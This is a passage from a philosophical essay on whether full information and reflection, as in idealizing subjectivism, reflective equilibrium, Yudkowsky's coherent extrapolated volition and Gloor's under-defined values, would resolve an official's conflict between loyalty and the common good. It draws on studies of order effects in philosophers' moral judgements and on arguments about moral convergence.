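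Wavering can do much more harm than this. Someone who switches every few years between working to prevent human extinction and working to reduce suffering may never become good at either. Staying with one career is then better by either value, though which career is best depends on the value. This is a strong reason to stick to a plan, but the person can do that without caring any less about the other cause.

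If someone cannot keep to any plan because the value they neglect keeps drawing them back, weakening one of the values may be the only way to serve either, even if they choose which one by coin toss, as with the two mind factions. The change would then be worthwhile, but only in the way that agreeing on a side of the road can be worthwhile for two drivers, who need to choose the same side but could choose either.

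## Would full information and reflection end the conflict?

An official who puts off ranking loyalty and the common good may hope to rank them after more thought. The official's idealised values are what the official would value after full information and careful reflection. Perhaps those values are consistent, and the present conflict exists only because the official has not finished thinking. The conflict would then have an answer even if there were no moral facts, because the answer would depend on what the official would come to value.

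In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith calls the theory behind this hope "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, that person would value it after suitable idealisation. The "because" distinguishes the theory from moral realism, which holds that ideal thinkers value the right things because they have recognised an independent truth.

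In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Learning this one fact would correct him. In another, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up this last belief, but no further fact about suits or children requires him to. The official's problem is more like Giovanni's than Alfred's.

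### Reflective equilibrium

The usual method for a case like Giovanni's is to compare a person's judgements about particular cases with their general principles, change whichever seems less secure, and repeat until the two fit and nothing more needs to change. John Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

Someone who approves of Ord's trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, but also judges world B better than world A, has not yet reached equilibrium. The first judgement requires a weight for suffering below 2, and the second requires a weight above 10. If they value simple theories, they will probably keep a single weight and give up one judgement. If they value fidelity to intuition, they may keep both judgements and give mild and extreme suffering different weights. Carlsmith asks how anyone could decide how much simplicity should count. In science, we can favour whichever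 balance between simplicity and fit most often leads to the truth. But if a moral view is correct because reflection leads to it, there is no independent truth to check it against. One reply is to use the standards of reasoning that work in physics and mathematics. Carlsmith answers that if simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, that is no reason to value it where there is no independent truth.

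The order in which people consider cases may matter too. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, mentions a model in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they reach equilibrium. In that model, someone who considers the trade first might settle on a weight below 2 and later dismiss their feeling that B is better than A. Someone who considers the two worlds first might settle on a weight above 10 and later reject the trade. Both would have considered the same cases with the same facts.

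### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed idealised values as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If the diamond is in box B, giving Fred box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extend this idea to humankind as a whole by working out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and "had grown up farther together".

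The wish to be a better person can settle some conflicts. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants. Carlsmith questions this step in a similar case, because a desire to be rid of a desire is still only a desire, and it is not obvious why it should take priority. The wish to be better would help the official even less, since he or she may want both to be someone who never betrays a friend and to be less partial to friends.

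The phrase about growing up together reflects Yudkowsky's view that the AI, when predicting who people would become, should include their influence on each other, especially influences that make them kinder, rather than imagine each person deciding alone in a padded cell. In *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, Sotala interpreted this part of the proposal as an attempt to model social influences on moral intuitions, and so to help resolve intrinsic conflicts. Such influences could settle a conflict, but an official might come to favour reporting after growing up further among auditors, and silence after growing up further among old friends. The proposal therefore needs a way to choose whom people grow up with, or a reason to expect that the choice makes no difference.

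Yudkowsky did not assume that people's wishes would always agree. He used "spread" for cases where the prediction could come out in several ways, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not decided by majority vote.

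Yudkowsky suggested that where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's wishes as a whole proved too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it extrapolated our wishes far ahead and predicted that we would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot now understand. That may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Before he finished the essay, he came to doubt that these detailed rules belonged in the AI's starting design.

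The proposal therefore does not promise to resolve every conflict. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying theory of morality for people to discover, and expected that they would have to reach an answer "by making the decision". It is also not always possible to leave options open. If the official has until Friday to report the theft, an adviser who waits past Friday for the official's wishes to become coherent has in effect decided against reporting it.

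### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith has long been drawn to idealizing subjectivism, but he thinks indeterminacy, circularity and passivity make idealised values a poor substitute for moral facts.

Indeterminacy is the possibility that idealisation has no single result. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. It is unclear whether their ideal self should have read it. The altruist might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would call it an insight afterwards. More information does not obviously help. If we cannot work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, as followers of Hume believe, then the official who cannot derive a ranking from some of the facts cannot derive one from all of them.

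This last argument is sound, but it concerns only what facts can justify. Learning all the facts might still cause the official to feel strongly in favour of one option, as Hume expected. However, learning the same facts in a different order might cause the opposite feeling.

Choosing which process of idealisation to use leads to circularity. We could use the one the official currently prefers, but the official may be torn about that too, and letting this preference decide would mean the official could never be mistaken about it. We could use the one an idealised official would prefer, but we would first have to know how to idealise the official. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about how to vote to settle it by the best voting procedure. It is also not enough for a process to produce someone who approves of it, since brainwashing could make people care only about paperclips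 and feel grateful for having been brainwashed.

The third problem, passivity, would affect even an official who already had full information. Telling this official to do "whatever you would do with full information" does not help, because the official still has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point create their values instead of trying to match those of an ideal self, a position close to Chang's view of commitment. Carlsmith allows that the problem is less serious for theories based on desires, because a desire can arise without anyone choosing it.

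Idealised values still have some use despite these problems. Carlsmith thinks none of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. Every idealised version of the official might likewise refuse to cover up a theft that left a clinic without medicines. Reflection might then rank the options in extreme cases but not in less extreme ones.

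### Gloor's under-defined values

To make ideal reflection concrete, Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with unlimited time and a superintelligent AI adviser. People there can run simulations of themselves to find out, for instance, what they would value if they had read the philosopher Peter Singer after the discussion site LessWrong instead of before it. At the end, they have to specify their values precisely.

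Gloor calls someone's values "under-defined" if the person's beliefs and psychology don't pick out a single set of values as theirs. One sign is that small changes in how the person reflects lead to firm but very different convictions. Another is that the person knows everything relevant and still has no conviction. Values can be more or less under-defined, and this is often harmless because the gaps don't affect anything the person has to decide.

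He also argues that people cannot set up the retreat without making value judgements, such as:

- **Company.** Years alone could make people lonely and bored, but companions would make their own values seem more appealing.
- **Urgency.** The outside world is on pause, so nobody needs rescuing. People who came to care about a cause out of desperation might lose that concern.
- **Competition.** Without rivals to impress, people might think more honestly, or they might adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary life.
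- **Changes to the mind.** People have to decide whether they would trust a cleverer or more sensitive version of themselves.

Someone who makes these judgements is already forming convictions. Gloor asks why people who are qualified to do that before they reflect could not also form other moral convictions that early. The official has years of experience of friendship but has never designed a simulation of centuries of thought, so it would be odd to trust the official's judgements about the simulation but not those about friendship.

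This is a good reason not to treat reflection as neutral, but it doesn't show that the judgements change the outcome. The official might reach the same verdict whether reflecting alone or with others, and whether the audit is paused or about to begin. Gloor recommends open-minded reflection to people who don't yet understand their options. He objects only to people putting off every conviction because they believe the right values are already there to be discovered.

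People can also have convictions without believing that everyone else should share them. Gloor compares them to athletes who want to be fit. One trains for marathons and another for sprints, and neither needs to think the other has misunderstood fitness. On this view, an official who would put loyalty first after reflection need not be wrong about anything, even if another would put the common good first.

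### The realist's reply

A moral realist can reply that good reflection tracks a truth, so separate attempts at it should reach the same conclusion, as careful calculations of the 1,000th digit of π do. If hearing the arguments in a different order changes someone's conclusion, at least one of the conclusions is mistaken. Realism also offers a way out of the circle about procedures, because the best way to reflect is whichever most reliably finds the moral truth, just as the best judge of the time is the person whose answers match the actual time.

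There is no agreed way to check a moral conclusion as we can check an estimate of the time against a clock. Realism doesn't guarantee convergence either. In a comment under his post, Carlsmith distinguishes a realism on which idealised attitudes always converge on the truth from one on which they may not. If the second kind is true, the official could reflect perfectly and never discover which value has priority.

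Gloor compares someone who is unsure about morality to a person looking into fog. There may be one mountain behind it, which would make realism true, or several that people could reasonably choose between. In an earlier post, *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, he argued that confident realism and moral uncertainty do not go together. One reason may be that someone who cannot see through the fog has little basis for being sure that there is exactly one mountain behind it. A realist could answer that we know π has exactly one 1,000th digit before we calculate it. But we know this because we know how π is defined, and the realist would need a similar reason to think that loyalty and the common good have a definite order.

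### How stable philosophers' judgements are

If reflection makes moral judgements more reliable, professional philosophers should be less easily swayed by irrelevant details than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch to divert it towards one person. The other was to put someone in its path, either by pushing a hiker or by dropping a person through a trapdoor.

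The order of the cases made a large difference. The share of participants who rated the switch and the push as morally equal was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. Across the push and trapdoor versions, the share of ethics professors who rated the two actions equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

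The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people unless someone intervened. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers whose first scenario described the results in terms of deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those whose first scenario described the same results in terms of lives saved.

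Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects and found a slightly more favourable result for philosophers. Overall, the wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, only the laypeople gave significantly different answers depending on whether the question mentioned the five people saved or the one killed. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

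The findings about general principles are less clear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect was endorsed by 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference. Philosophers also remained divided after years of study, since about four in ten in the later experiment did not endorse the doctrine.

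These experiments suggest one way that ideal reflection could depend on the order in which people consider cases. People's ratings of the switch case tended to move towards the rating they had just given the other case. A wish to be consistent can therefore preserve the influence of whichever case came first, and reflective equilibrium relies on that wish. The experiments do not show that ideal reflection would depend on order, because a few minutes with a questionnaire are very different from a lifetime of reflection.

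### Whether moral arguments change conduct

Reflection can end a practical conflict only if people act on its results. Evidence that moral arguments affect conduct was scarce until recently. Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* reviewed two studies of honesty and two of charitable donations. It found no overall effect of ethics teaching, but the data were too limited for a firm conclusion.

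Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a controlled experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers described preliminary results in The Jordan Times, based on dining-card records of nearly 6,000 purchases by 476 students. Meat purchases fell from 52% to 45% among the students who had studied meat eating, and stayed lower for a few weeks. They didn't change in the other group.

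A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), involved 730 students, half of whom also watched a video with footage from factory farms. According to a summary of the same title by Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, 34% of the students who answered a later questionnaire said they would avoid factory-farmed meat. Even so, 32% of the larger purchases by students who made this pledge contained meat, compared with 47% for classmates who didn't and 53% for students outside the class. Some of the students who pledged may have eaten less meat before the class, so the gap between them and their classmates doesn't measure its effect.

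These experiments are good evidence that an argument, together with discussion and sometimes a video, can change what some people do. They don't show that the change was towards the truth, or that students who heard equally skilful arguments on both sides would eventually agree. A student who pledges to avoid meat but keeps buying it also shows that a person may rank one value above another and still not act on that ranking.

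### Convergence between people

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against expecting more reflection to bring people's moral views closer together, even though people already agree on many moral matters. Much of this agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support curing diseases. They would disagree much more if technology allowed them to design whole lives around their theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have not reflected very much so far, so their views may move further apart as they continue, just as two people who start together and walk in any direction will still be close after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

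Moral progress is weak evidence for convergence too. Liberal values may have spread because of how particular wars and revolutions turned out, because they suit post-industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church, under pressure from the US government, announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

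The argument against convergence differs depending on whether there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view may seem so strange to most people that they would avoid learning it or decline to follow it. If there are not, convergence would require people to agree on many details, such as which experiences are best and how to trade off different goods. People also disagree about how to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people who start with different intuitions should settle all these details in the same way.

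They are more hopeful about compromise. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could shape our own galaxy while utilitarians shaped the others. Such trades work when the sides care most about different things. They leave the moral disagreement unresolved, and they would help the official only if some option largely satisfied each value.

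Convergence between people is also separate from the end of a conflict within one person. One official might always end up putting loyalty first and another the common good. They would disagree, but neither would be torn. Conversely, everyone might agree after perfect reflection that neither silence nor reporting is better, and an official who accepted this could still feel torn.

### What agreement after reflection would show

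Even if everyone who reflected carefully came to agree, they might not have discovered a truth. Ten thermometers from the same factory can give the same wrong reading because they share a fault. People could similarly agree because they share an evolutionary history, many of the same books and perhaps, in future, the same AI advisers.

Suppose agreement has a 90% chance if reflection finds a moral truth, and an 80% chance if shared influences alone shape people's conclusions. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in each explanation should respond to agreement by raising their credence in the first only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. Agreement between groups with unrelated histories would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 70% chance on the first explanation and a 10% chance on the second, that credence should rise from 0.5 to about 0.88. So it matters whether beings with very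 different starting points, such as aliens or AI systems, would reach the same views as humans. But agreement from an AI that had learned its values from human writing would not be independent evidence.

Disagreement would not refute realism either, because some people may have reflected badly. It would count against realism more heavily if nobody could find an error on either side. Repeated runs of reflection like those Gloor imagines could provide evidence of several kinds:

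| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The official reaches the same ranking whatever the order of arguments, company or adviser | The conflict was unfinished thinking |
| Each run ends in a firm ranking, but a different order produces a different ranking | The official's values are under-defined |
| The official has no ranking at the end of nearly every run | Reflection cannot rank the options, perhaps because neither is better |
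| People agree only when they share a culture or an adviser | Shared influence |
| Groups with unrelated histories agree, and people who changed their minds can identify their earlier mistake | Discovery of a truth |

Nobody can run these tests in full, but researchers could run a modest version. They could randomly vary the order in which philosophy students learn rival theories and compare the students' views several years later. If the differences shrank over time, that would support the hope that reflection corrects for its starting point. If they lasted among students who knew the same arguments, that would support Gloor's view.

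The official can try something similar over a few days, thinking the case through one evening from the friend's side and another evening from the side of the people who depend on the fund. If the verdict changes with the starting point, the official has reason not to trust either verdict yet.
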